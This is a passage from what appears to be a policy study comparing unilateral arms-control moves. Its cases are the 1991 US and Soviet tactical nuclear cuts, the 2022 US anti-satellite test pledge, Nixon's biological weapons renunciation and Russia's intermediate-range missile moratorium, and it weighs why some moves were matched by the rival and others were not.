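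Existing trust is therefore a more likely explanation. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START two months before, their governments had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Bush had telephoned Gorbachev as soon as the coup collapsed. This trust made it easier to agree quickly and probably helps explain why neither leader insisted on inspections.

But Soviet officials did not trust every proposal on Bush's list. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that they reacted uniformly and strongly negatively when Bartholomew's team proposed scrapping land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described these missiles as the workhorse of the Soviet arsenal. The Americans kept most of their own multiple-warhead missiles in submarines, which the proposal did not touch. Soviet officials suspected an attempt to gain an advantage and said that any such deal should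 include the submarine missiles. That same week, the same officials accepted other proposals from the same American delegation, on which the Soviet Union had less to lose if the Americans were insincere.

Bush's next offer, in January 1992, partly met this objection by adding a cut of about a third in the warheads on American submarine missiles. His bargain with Yeltsin became the START II treaty of January 1993, which never entered into force.

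Both governments feared for the security of the warheads, which gave them a reason to act regardless of what they thought of each other. Tactical weapons were smaller than long-range ones, easier to move and spread over more places. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" involving the Soviet missile forces during the coup, and Washington was unsure who controlled the arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* attributed Bush's haste over short-range weapons to the prospect of unrest in the Soviet republics.

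The same fear is harder to document in Moscow. Bidgood and Revill find it unclear whether worries about nuclear command influenced the Soviet reply. American analysts believed they did, and the National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) named central control over nuclear weapons as a major aim of Gorbachev's proposals on long-range forces. Koch thinks the tactical weapons still deployed outside Russia gave Gorbachev a powerful motive to reciprocate. A government in Kyiv or Minsk might refuse to hand over warheads that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, but it could more easily agree if Russia was going to destroy them and the United States was destroying its own.

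The Soviet military's actions support her. Corin reports that it had begun to bring tactical weapons home in 1990, and that by early 1991 only Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan still had any outside Russia. If this is right, the National Security Archive goes too far in claiming that without the exchange, warheads would have remained in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union collapsed. It also means that Soviet commanders were already worried before Bush made his offer, and that the offer helped them finish something they had started.

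A paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October fits this account. According to *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991), it set distant deadlines for destroying the weapons: 1995 for naval ones, 1996 for air-defence warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. But withdrawal was to start at once and take only eight or nine months for the fleet. Collecting the warheads first is what a government would have done if it feared losing control of them, whereas it might have hurried the destruction if it mainly wanted to impress Washington.

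Gorbachev welcomed talks on nuclear security, but he seemed to prefer discussing storage and transport technology to revealing how his forces handled their weapons. When the two delegations met on 7 October, Bartholomew remarked that Gorbachev's speech had not answered Bush's proposal to discuss the command and control of strategic weapons (National Security Archive, *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations*, 1991).

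The remaining explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its arsenal. Vitaly Katayev, a defence official on the Central Committee staff, estimated that the measures in Gorbachev's speech would save 12,150 million roubles and cost 1,117 million to carry out, which gives the net saving of about 11 billion mentioned earlier. Bidgood and Revill put this at $262.7 million, which implies an exchange rate of 42 roubles to the dollar. The rouble was not freely convertible in 1991, so any dollar figure mostly reflects the rate chosen. The same sum would be $1.1 billion at 10 roubles to the dollar and $110 million at 100.

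In Katayev's breakdown of the savings, also translated by the National Security Archive (1991), eliminating the tactical weapons would save 1,758 million roubles, but dismantling and storing them would cost 960 million. That left a net saving of about 800 million, roughly 7 per cent of the total. The largest saving, 4,700 million, appears to have come from cutting 700,000 troops, which Bush had not mentioned. Poverty explains the troop cut well, and also the reduction to 5,000 long-range warheads, but it is a weak explanation for the tactical cuts that Bush most wanted.

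Apart from any money the cuts saved, Gorbachev may have wanted to appear cooperative because he needed Western help. On the day of his speech, he also met Michel Camdessus, the head of the International Monetary Fund, to formalise the Soviet Union's entry into the fund.

Fear for the warheads' safety best explains why Gorbachev matched the tactical cuts. Money and existing plans explain much of what he offered on long-range forces, and trust made both steps easier. The sequence fits Osgood's scheme better than the signalling model, because the Soviet government responded while many of its officials were still suspicious. But it does not fully confirm the scheme, because the Soviet government had urgent reasons of its own to do most of what Bush asked.

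### Pledges without inspectors

Neither government promised to let the other verify its cuts. The Americans who designed the package disliked formal arms control because, in their experience, each side kept weapons it did not need to have something to trade. Without inspections, each government could observe the other's parked bombers but had no good way to count nuclear artillery shells in a bunker.

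The two delegations that met in Moscow in October 1991 agreed to send each other regular progress reports. The reports were detailed at first, but the Russian ones gradually became less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped.

Even so, the early results were impressive. By July 1992 the United States had removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea and all its tactical ones from Europe except aircraft bombs. Russia had brought home the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics by that spring, within months of the Soviet collapse. Corin estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

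Sceptics reply that this would have happened anyway. The United States had already retired several types of tactical weapon before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons on Gorbachev's and Yeltsin's lists would have become obsolete and been dismantled in any case (cited in Corin). He may have been right about the total by 1999, but the exchange mattered most for its timing. A few months made a great difference in the winter of 1991, because warheads left in Ukraine or Belarus to become obsolete would have belonged, in practice, to new states with their own ideas about what to do with them.

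It is uncertain how fully Russia kept its word. American officials had serious doubts within a year or two. At a 2000 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Russian delegation reported that Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its unilateral initiatives and had finished removing tactical weapons from surface ships and multi-purpose submarines, but nobody outside the Russian government could confirm this.

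Some of the disagreement came from wording. Gorbachev had promised to move many weapons into "central storage", which many American observers took to mean a few sites far from any base. In practice it seems to have meant that a special directorate of the defence ministry took charge of the warheads instead of the navy, army or air force. Russia could therefore store the warheads near the units that would use them and still say it had kept the promise. Treaty negotiators would probably have argued over the definition for months, and Bush wanted to avoid that kind of delay.

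Outsiders have trouble checking even the American side. Joshua Handler, then a researcher at Princeton University, found that the United States had pledged to destroy its entire stock of 850 Lance warheads. According to government documents released later, it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The first figure was most likely wrong, but the discrepancy shows that an observer who does not know how many warheads there were learns little from a pledge to destroy "all" of them.

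Handler's estimates, which Corin reports, give the best picture of the first decade:

| | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical nuclear weapons | 7,165 | 1,670 |
| Soviet, later Russian, tactical nuclear weapons | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 |

Both arsenals fell by at least three-quarters. The size of the Soviet arsenal before the cuts is uncertain by 6,700 weapons, nearly as many as were in the whole American tactical arsenal in 1991. These estimates are also 25 years old, so they measure what followed the pledges, not the size of either arsenal today.

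Attempts to turn the pledges into a treaty failed. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 that their next round of talks would cover tactical weapons, but the consultations ended in 2000 without a result. When the US Senate approved the New START treaty on long-range weapons in December 2010, it required the president to seek talks with Russia on verifiable reductions in tactical weapons, in effect ruling out another exchange of unverified promises. The United States did retire its stored nuclear Tomahawks that year without asking for anything in return, almost two decades after Gorbachev had offered to destroy all naval tactical weapons if Washington did the same.

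By then the two governments no longer agreed that the pledges were in force. Washington considered them firm political commitments. According to Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, several Russian officials denied that they were, and many reportedly saw them as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak. The circumstances that had made Moscow quick to respond in 1991 thus gave later Russian governments a reason to disown the pledges.

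None of the officials Koch interviewed considered the initiatives a failure. They had helped prepare the initiatives, so they had a stake in that judgement. But they had also been willing to make the American cuts without any Soviet response, and by that standard even a partly kept Russian promise was a gain.

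## Recruiting other states: the US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at Cosmos 1408, a Soviet-era satellite about 480 kilometres up, and broke it into more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Five months later the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out tests of this kind. Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), a study of how governments received the promise, quotes Audrey Schaffer, the director for space policy at the US National Security Council, as saying the Russian test "really spurred us to action".

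Kamala Harris announced the pledge on 18 April 2022 at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The United States wanted it to become an international norm, so the pledge could succeed even if Russia did not reciprocate.

### What the wording leaves out

According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the United States committed "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth to its target without first going into orbit.

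The pledge covers only destructive tests, so the United States may still fire the same missile at an empty point in space. It does not cover lasers, jammers or attacks by one satellite on another. The United States may also develop, build and keep the missiles. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* points out that the pledge does not rule out using them in a war. The foundation, an American group that works on the sustainable use of space, strongly supports the pledge.

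The pledge's narrow wording was at least partly deliberate. A senior official from an allied country told Sooi that Washington chose the words "destructive" and "direct-ascent" to keep some freedom to operate in space. But the wording also has a practical advantage, because it covers the one activity a state could hardly hide.

### A breach that anyone can see

When a missile hits a satellite, anyone tracking it finds a spreading cloud of fragments in place of a single object on a predictable path. In 2021 a private company, COMSPOC, mapped the path of debris from a Russian anti-satellite missile test over the first 24 hours, and Breaking Defense's *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm* included the map. Some pieces barely missed the International Space Station, where the crew, including Russian cosmonauts, took shelter. Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, said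 the test had also endangered Chinese astronauts. The number of trackable pieces later rose to more than 1,800, and in June 2022 the station had to move to avoid some of them.

Rivals, allies and satellite companies can all tell whether such a test has happened without sending an inspector to the launch site. They could not all check the nuclear cuts of 1991. An official from one Western government told Sooi that the pledge appealed partly because it could be verified.

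How long the debris stays up depends mainly on the altitude of the collision. India destroyed a satellite in 2019, creating hundreds of fragments, but trackers could find only one still in orbit three years later. China's January 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, by the Secure World Foundation's count.

Tracking debris cannot show whether an event was a "test". Russia and Iran complained that the American proposal did not define the word. A Russian expert whom Sooi interviewed asked where to draw the line between testing an anti-satellite weapon and testing a missile defence, since the two use much the same technology. Tracking debris also reveals little about whether a state is improving its missiles without hitting anything. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT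 Tests*, Russia had fired its Nudol system at points in space several times before hitting Cosmos 1408 with it.

### What the United States gave up

The United States last destroyed a satellite in 2008, when the Navy fired a modified missile-defence interceptor from a ship at an American spy satellite that had stopped responding and was falling back to Earth. George W. Bush's administration said it had acted for safety reasons. Most outside experts thought it wanted to show that it could shoot down satellites, as China had done a year earlier.

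Under the pledge, the United States can no longer test a new missile against a real satellite or answer a rival's test with one of its own. It also gave up tests at low altitude, where the debris falls out of orbit quickly. In July 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had told the Pentagon to avoid creating "long-lived" debris, a term that Breaking Defense reported was meant to leave some flexibility. The 2022 pledge makes no exception for tests whose debris is short-lived.

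The pledge may not rule out another operation like the one in 2008. A Chinese expert told Sooi that Washington had never admitted that the 2008 operation was a test, so it could repeat it and give the same explanation.

There is a case that the United States gave up almost nothing by making the pledge, since it had not destroyed a satellite in the previous 14 years. The Secure World Foundation (2025) notes that the country has no acknowledged programme for a direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon, though it does have working missile-defence interceptors. Panda and Silverstein add that if the United States wanted new ways to attack satellites, it would probably choose other weapons, because these missiles do uncontrollable damage and everyone knows at once who fired them. Destroying one satellite also achieves less than it used to, now that militaries rely on large networks of them.

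On the other hand, no administration since Jimmy Carter's had been willing to formally limit the military's use of anti-satellite weapons, even with a non-binding promise. Breaking Defense called the pledge the first formal US commitment to constrain military activities in space, and Michael Gleason, a retired Air Force officer at the Aerospace Corporation, described it as "a huge unilateral commitment".

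But the Defense Department was one of the pledge's earliest and biggest supporters, and a senior official there said the Pentagon was "out stumping for it". The armed forces depend heavily on satellites that debris could destroy. In the same year, the administration asked Congress for $24.5 billion for military space capabilities, which included the largest increase ever. So in 2022 the pledge ruled out almost nothing that the Pentagon wanted to do. It did make a later reversal more awkward, and each additional state that joined added to the awkwardness.

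A rival could learn little about American aims from the pledge. Dominating space would require orbits free of debris at least as much as sharing it would, so the United States would have had good reason to stop testing with either aim.

### How Moscow and Beijing read it

The first responses were mixed. In May 2022, at the opening session of a UN working group on threats in space, Russia called the pledge a positive response to practical proposals for preventing an arms race in space. China welcomed any measure that served that goal, but objected that the pledge was narrow and suggested that Washington was seeking an advantage under the guise of arms control. In October, Russia, China and five other states, including North Korea and Syria, said in a joint statement that such commitments were "a step in the right direction" but insufficient.

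Russia and China were much harsher on 1 November, when the General Assembly's committee on disarmament voted on an American resolution asking every state to make the pledge. The Russian delegation called the pledge a "purely declarative step" and complained that the United States had proposed the resolution only after successfully testing anti-satellite weapons. It said the Americans were trying to distract attention from their plans to dominate space. The Chinese delegation said that the "motives and sincerity of this initiative are dubious" and called it "a cheat move". It accused the United States of hypocrisy for proposing a limit that would leave its own build-up in space untouched.

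The accusation has some basis, since the United States stopped testing after it knew its weapon worked and kept every other way of attacking satellites. But Russia and China had both destroyed satellites as well, Russia less than a year before the vote. Russian diplomats also argued that the pledge would leave some states with a sword and others without a shield. That fairly describes Iran's position but not Russia's, since Russia already had such a weapon. A South African official, speaking personally, told Sooi of similar unease about rich countries telling poorer ones not to catch up.

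The experts Sooi interviewed gave reasons that seem closer to what the two governments stood to lose. The Chinese expert said that once a country has shown that its missile works, it has no technical need to test again, and that foreign pressure and legal liability also discourage testing. But a country under severe threat might destroy a satellite to show its determination, the expert said, and Beijing wants to keep that option as a deterrent. The expert insisted that this did not mean China was planning another test.

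The Russian expert pointed to Ukraine, whose army relies on commercial satellites. Russian officials have said publicly that such satellites could become legitimate targets. A vote against anti-satellite missile tests would have undercut that warning, even though the expert doubted that Moscow wanted to use the missiles in the war. The expert also linked the issue to Russia's long-standing fear of American missile defences, which rely on satellites.

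China and Russia say they would prefer a treaty. Their draft would ban weapons placed in space and the threat or use of force against objects there. The Chinese delegation argued that only a legally binding agreement can prevent an arms race, and that the United States keeps avoiding one. The United States objects that the draft does not properly define a weapon in space and provides no good way to check compliance. France has complained that the draft does not deal with all threats from the ground, such as anti-satellite missiles. Panda and Silverstein note that China and Russia do not accept that these missiles are space weapons.

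Each side would start with the weapons that worry it most. The United States wants to limit missiles that could hit its satellites, while Russia and China want to limit weapons in orbit that could shoot down their missiles. Their demand for a treaty first probably reflects a real concern, but it is also convenient. UN talks on such a treaty have been deadlocked for decades, so a government that insists on it first can keep refusing smaller steps indefinitely.

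### Pledges, votes and companies

Canada followed the United States in May 2022. By early December, when France joined, nine countries had made the same commitment, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The remaining members of the European Union joined as a group in 2023, and Costa Rica and Norway brought the total to 37 that October. In January 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 38 states, including the United States, which suggests that only about one had joined in 15 months.

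The resolution attracted far more support. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 77/41 on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Twenty states did not vote, including North Korea, which normally votes against anything the United States sponsors. The resolution calls on all states to commit not to conduct these tests and describes the commitment as "an urgent, initial measure" (UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022)).

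The result was almost the same as in the committee five weeks earlier. SpaceNews reported that the Central African Republic had voted for the text in November and then against it in December, for unclear reasons.

The totals look less impressive if one considers only the four states that have destroyed satellites with missiles:

| State | Last destroyed a satellite this way | Made the pledge? | Vote on resolution 77/41 |
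|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | Yes, April 2022 | For |
| China | 2007 | No | Against |
| India | 2019 | No | Abstained |
| Russia | 2021 | No | Against |

India said it preferred a legally binding agreement covering all threats in space, and that a different UN committee should deal with debris.

A vote for the resolution does not commit a state to anything, and about four times as many states have voted for it as have made the pledge. Brazil co-sponsored the resolution but had not made the pledge by October 2023. The South African official explained that three short paragraphs were easy to support, but a national commitment needed technical and legal experts that many developing countries lack. A diplomat from the Philippines thought that countries with the missiles should make the pledge first.

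Debris was probably the main reason so many developing countries voted in favour. Their satellites are often simpler and less able to avoid fragments, so they could support the text out of self-interest without taking sides between the United States and Russia.

The foundation also recruited companies. Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban* reported that the foundation's statement supporting the pledge launched with signatures from 26 firms in nine countries. By January 2025, 54 firms from 17 countries had signed. The first signatories came from the United States, its allies and India, but not from Russia or China. Companies cannot commit their governments, but they can lobby them, and an Indian satellite operator may be able to persuade the Indian government more easily than an American diplomat could.

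In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson writes that Italy proposed in 2025 that states consider making the commitment legally binding. This would partly answer the objection that a political promise is worth little, but not the objection, shared by Russia, China and India, that the pledge is too narrow. The Russian expert had told Sooi that Moscow would not be interested in a binding measure on these missiles alone, and the Chinese expert thought such a limited treaty would be too small a result for decades of work.

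Erickson also observes that supporters have passed only one resolution on the subject. Russia has proposed its own resolution every year since 2014, calling on states to promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. Two more states made that promise in 2025. The American campaign started faster, but its sponsors have done less to sustain it.

### The pledge under the second Trump administration

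Donald Trump's administration does not appear to have reaffirmed or withdrawn the pledge. It has no expiry date, so formally it still stands. But it is only a statement of policy, and a government that no longer believed in it could say nothing until it wanted to test.

The administration has shown much less interest in restraint in its other decisions on space. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes an order of January 2025 for a missile-defence system, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. If the United States builds them, it will be the first state to openly deploy weapons in space. An order of December 2025 was titled "Ensuring American Space Superiority". In autumn 2025, the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Washington objected to the resolution's mention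 of the Russian and Chinese draft treaty, as it had during Trump's first term.

None of this breaks the pledge, which doesn't cover weapons in orbit. But interceptors in orbit could also attack satellites, and Russian and Chinese diplomats had warned in 2022 that the Americans would limit ground-based missiles while seeking superiority in space. A different administration made the later decisions, so they don't prove that Biden's officials were insincere, but a rival planning for the long term still has to consider both administrations.

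The pledge's best protection is probably that the armed forces still benefit from it. In January 2024 General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, warned that a destructive war in space would endanger the satellites American troops rely on. The Secure World Foundation, urging US leaders to keep the commitment, similarly argued that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and the United States would suffer most.

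### Has anyone tested since?

No state appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, which covers events up to 28 February 2026, reports no new test in its summary and attributes the debris to the same four countries.

The debris counts are consistent with this. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, written when 34 states had followed the United States, put the number of pieces from destructive tests over 60 years at more than 6,850. The 2026 report gives 6,904. India's test alone created hundreds of pieces, so the difference of at most about 50 is probably due to trackers finding more fragments from old tests.

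The period since the pledge is too short to credit it with the absence of tests. Four states destroyed satellites with missiles in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. At that rate, about one such test would be expected between April 2022 and February 2026. If tests occur at random, the chance of none in that time is a little over one in three, even if the pledge had no effect. An 11-year gap also separated the American operation of 2008 from the Indian test of 2019, when no state had made such a promise.

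Russia and China have other reasons to refrain from destructive tests. Both already know their missiles work. China is putting more of its own satellites into low orbits, where debris would threaten them. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of a US national laboratory, finds that China is increasingly interested in "soft-kill" weapons, which can disable a satellite without smashing it and carry less risk of escalation. If that is right, China may never want to repeat its 2007 test, whatever other states think.

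The norm has not stopped work on the missiles either. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that China has three types of ground-based anti-satellite missile, and the foundation's 2026 report examines claims that it may have a new interceptor. China has not made the pledge, but neither programme would breach it if it had.

A norm can still affect a state that rejects it, by making a test more damaging diplomatically. Russian diplomats know that 155 governments, including many whose support Moscow wants on other matters, have voted for a text that calls on states to give up these tests. That may weigh against a test the next time the Russian military proposes one. But there is no public sign that officials in either country have called off a test for this reason, and the Chinese expert's account suggests that the norm would be weakest in a crisis, when a test would be most tempting.

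The norm probably has more influence on states that have not yet tested. France and Japan have both joined, and Panda and Silverstein had listed them among the countries with the expertise to develop such a weapon quickly. The pledge most restrains the United States, which could carry out a test but would have to break its word to do so.

### Did it matter that the idea was American?

Tong Zhao argues in Bidgood and Revill's annex that Moscow and Beijing now oppose a sensible arms control measure more strongly if it comes from Washington than if a third country proposes it. He uses the US anti-satellite pledge as his example. He advises governments that want such measures to give up the credit and let other countries lead, particularly those in the Global South.

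Sooi's interviews support him. The Russian expert said Moscow voted as it did partly because Russia's adversaries were promoting the resolution. The Chinese expert said it is very hard for China to support an American initiative in the present climate, and just as hard for the United States to support a Chinese one. Diplomats from other countries thought the two governments had stayed out mainly for political reasons.

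The sponsors made some effort to share the credit. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the United States submitted the resolution on behalf of eleven countries, including Brazil and Liberia. But the American delegation still submitted it, six months after an American vice president had announced the idea, and most of the other sponsors were American allies.

A text proposed by Brazil or Egypt might have done better. Those two countries later led the merger of two competing UN working groups on space, one focused on norms and the other on a treaty. Neither the United States nor Russia was well placed to propose that merger. The merged group could not agree on an agenda at its first session in April 2025, where Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections, but it adopted one in July.

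Even if another state had written the resolution, China would still have wanted to keep the option of testing in a crisis, and Russia would still have wanted to threaten the satellites that help Ukraine. US sponsorship also won votes, since Sooi lists American diplomacy among the reasons states supported the resolution. Zhao is probably right that US sponsorship made it easier for Russia and China to refuse, but they might well have refused anyway.

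His advice applies better to the resolution than to the pledge. Only a state that can destroy satellites gives anything up by promising not to, so one of the four states with that ability had to promise first. The United States could have done so and then left the campaign at the United Nations to Brazil, which had also supported Russia's resolution on weapons in space and would have been harder to dismiss as speaking for Washington.

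## Why the 1991 cuts were matched and the other two moves were not

Moscow answered Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts with cuts of its own. Reagan never joined Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, and Russia and China have not made the anti-satellite pledge. Several differences could explain this: how much the first country gave up, how much the governments already trusted each other, whether both sides had finished modernising their weapons, how the first country announced its move, and whether the rival had its own reasons to take the same step.

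| Possible cause of a match | Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | US nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Fits all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sacrifice by the mover | Small at first, larger by 1986 | Small for most of the weapons | Almost none | No |
| Trust already present | Little | A good deal | Very little | Yes |
| Both sides had finished modernising | No, the US build-up was under way | Nearly | All had working missiles, but other space weapons were advancing | Partly |
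| Private notice before publicity | One day | A few hours, with a briefing and a telephone call | Unclear | No |
| Rival's own interest in the step | Weak | Strong for tactical weapons | Mixed | Yes |

### Sacrifice and private notice

By 1986 the Soviet test halt was a greater sacrifice than either American step, yet the United States kept testing. In 1991 Bush mostly gave up weapons that his commanders were glad to lose. He had promised to cut spending without raising taxes, and by 1990 the federal deficit had reached $200 billion. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral cuts may have been a fast and easy way for him to save money.

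Gorbachev's two test halts allow a closer comparison, because both involved the same country, rival and activity. The October 1991 halt at first required less of his laboratories than the 1985 halt, yet it brought a quicker response, and Congress restricted American tests within a year. Bidgood and Revill follow von Hippel in thinking that the 1991 halt prompted the American law. Much else had changed since 1985, however.

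A defender of signalling theory could reply that only the rival's estimate of the sacrifice matters. Many American officials thought in 1985 that Moscow had already done its testing, and Russian diplomats called the satellite pledge merely declarative. The reply therefore explains both refusals, but it explains the 1991 match only if Soviet leaders believed that Bush was giving up a great deal. Chernyaev's diary records them arguing about the value of their own bombers, not about how much the Americans were losing.

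Private notice is no better an explanation. Bush had Gorbachev briefed and telephoned both him and Yeltsin, with whom he had never before discussed an arms control initiative. Gorbachev telephoned Bush an hour before announcing his reply on television. Bidgood and Revill think this personal approach may have helped, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the two leaders' good relationship or the size of the cuts.

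Washington had a full day's warning in 1985, more than the few hours Moscow had in 1991. Bush's conversation with Gorbachev probably mattered more than the timing, because Gorbachev could ask questions and Bush could find out that the answer would be positive. Such a conversation helps when the rival is already inclined to agree, but it would probably have made little difference to Reagan, who had left Gorbachev's private proposal of June 1985 unanswered for weeks.

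### Finished build-ups, trust and self-interest

A state halfway through a build-up loses more by stopping than one that has finished. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states that want their restraint matched to act when both sides are at a similar stage. This fits 1985, when the American build-up was well under way and the Soviet one was slowing. By 1991 both sides were cutting back. Gorbachev had announced in 1989 that he would cut weapons production by nearly 20 per cent. The United States had only four strategic programmes left by March 1990, and by August 1991 it had dropped its plans for new tactical missiles and artillery shells.

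The evidence for 1991 is weaker than the advice implies. Gorbachev's reply cancelled two missiles that were still being developed, so Soviet development had not stopped altogether. Bidgood and Revill themselves say in their chapter on the exchange that it is unclear how much the state of weapons development influenced what happened.

The satellite pledge fits less well. The United States, Russia and China had each shown that they could destroy a satellite, so in this narrow sense all three had finished, but neither Russia nor China joined. Bidgood and Revill expect nuclear powers to be less willing to reciprocate until their current modernisation levels off. They think there may already be openings in space and biological weapons, but the Russian and Chinese votes against the American resolution are discouraging for space.

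Differences in trust are consistent with all three outcomes. In 1985 most of Reagan's officials barely knew Gorbachev. By 1991 Bush had been dealing with him for six years, first as vice president, and their governments had just worked together against Iraq. The satellite pledge came less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will interpret a unilateral move correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. They also say that unilateral moves may be necessary when distrust is too deep for the two sides to work together. These claims are compatible, because a state can stop without its rival's consent. But a state that stops because distrust prevents cooperation should expect its rival to respond slowly or not at all.

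Trust cannot explain why Soviet officials accepted the tactical cuts but rejected the ban on multiple-warhead missiles in the same week. The level of trust, the state of the economy and the advance notice were the same for both proposals, which differed only in how well they served Soviet interests.

Inferring that a government wanted to match a step from the fact that it did would be circular, so evidence from before the move is more useful. Some exists for two of the cases. The Reagan administration had turned down a joint test halt in December 1984, and the Soviet military began bringing tactical weapons home in 1990. The evidence on the satellite pledge is weaker because it comes mainly from what experts said after Russia and China had refused.

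### A treaty and a secret programme

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is a useful check because a treaty followed even though the United States gave up little and apparently did not notify Moscow privately.

American tests on land and at sea had convinced the US Army that it could mount a large biological attack. But the President's Science Advisory Committee found that biological weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and did not keep well in storage. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great" and kept the chemical weapons, which it considered more useful. Nixon therefore gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. He could also expect some goodwill in return, at a time when he faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a review of American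 policy.

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that Moscow was changing its position. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft of a separate ban, and on 5 August the two superpowers put forward identical texts. The United States began destroying its stocks only in July 1971, so the Soviet Union had changed its position before there was any destruction to observe.

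Both governments had other reasons to hold the talks. Bidgood and Revill mention the Soviet Union's worsening relations with China and the expense of the arms race, which made better relations with Washington more attractive. Both governments also seem to have used the talks as a step toward nuclear negotiations that they cared about more.

All the while, the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme, which it later enlarged. The United States had published information about its own research and received the Soviet health minister at a converted site, but this openness revealed nothing about Soviet laboratories. Sergei Rogov, the director of a Russian institute that studies the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

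Such proof is especially difficult in biology. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park points out that forbidden research can look much like legitimate work, so more openness may not bring more confidence. He suggests that governments could more usefully share how they train their troops and who oversees their defensive research. A state that planned to use biological weapons on a large scale would need doctrine and exercises, which are harder to explain away than a laboratory.

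The Soviet government wanted a treaty but did not want to give up the weapons, so it signed the treaty in 1972 and kept the weapons. This supports self-interest as an explanation. It also shows the danger of judging a move by the agreement that follows, because the signatures made it look as if the move had been matched.

### Russia's missile moratorium of 2019–25

Vladimir Putin proposed Russia's moratorium in February 2019, a day after the United States formally announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost immediately, saying Russia had already deployed such missiles (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

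The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Washington had told its allies about four Russian battalions armed with the 9M729, the cruise missile that had prompted the United States to leave the treaty. If this was correct, Russia was promising not to deploy missiles it had already deployed. By matching the moratorium, the United States would have given up missiles of its own while the Russian ones stayed in place.

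Russia made some effort to answer this objection. In January 2019 it had displayed the 9M729 to foreign representatives, but the United States and most NATO members apparently ignored the display. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to show that the missile was not there. In exchange, he wanted to inspect American missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland.

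Washington became more receptive around the start of 2022, when it said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles and measures to make deployments more transparent. It withdrew from the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The moratorium was also easy to end, because it applied in each region only until American missiles appeared there. The US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to exercises in the Philippines in 2024 and in Australia in July 2025. On 4 August the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound, and TASS quoted it as saying the conditions for the moratorium had "vanished". An exercise may not count as a deployment, but Putin's wording left that judgment to Moscow.

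Dmitry Stefanovich, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the moratorium still helped slow the arms race in Europe. He says that Russia did not deploy the missiles on any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with the American count of four battalions, and Liang notes that Russia may since have formed a fifth. Stefanovich also acknowledges that Russia may have held back because it lacked the capacity to build more.

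Almost all the possible causes made refusal more likely in this case, so it does not help much in choosing between them. The governments distrusted each other, it was doubtful that the move involved a real sacrifice, and the United States was developing missiles of the same kind.

A more recent Russian offer is a better test of whether restraint requires trust. In September 2025 Moscow proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits on long-range nuclear weapons for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both still seemed to be informally observing the limits, despite poor relations. This may have been possible because neither had to dismantle anything.

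### Costly steps or irreversible ones

Bidgood and Revill advise a mover to combine sacrifice with irreversibility, but none of the five moves clearly did both. The Soviet test halt required a real sacrifice, at least in its second year, but Moscow could end it at any time. The satellite pledge and Russia's missile moratorium required little sacrifice and were easy to reverse. No rival matched any of these three moves. The American steps of 1969 and 1991 mostly required little sacrifice but were hard to undo, and Moscow responded to both, although it cheated in the first case.

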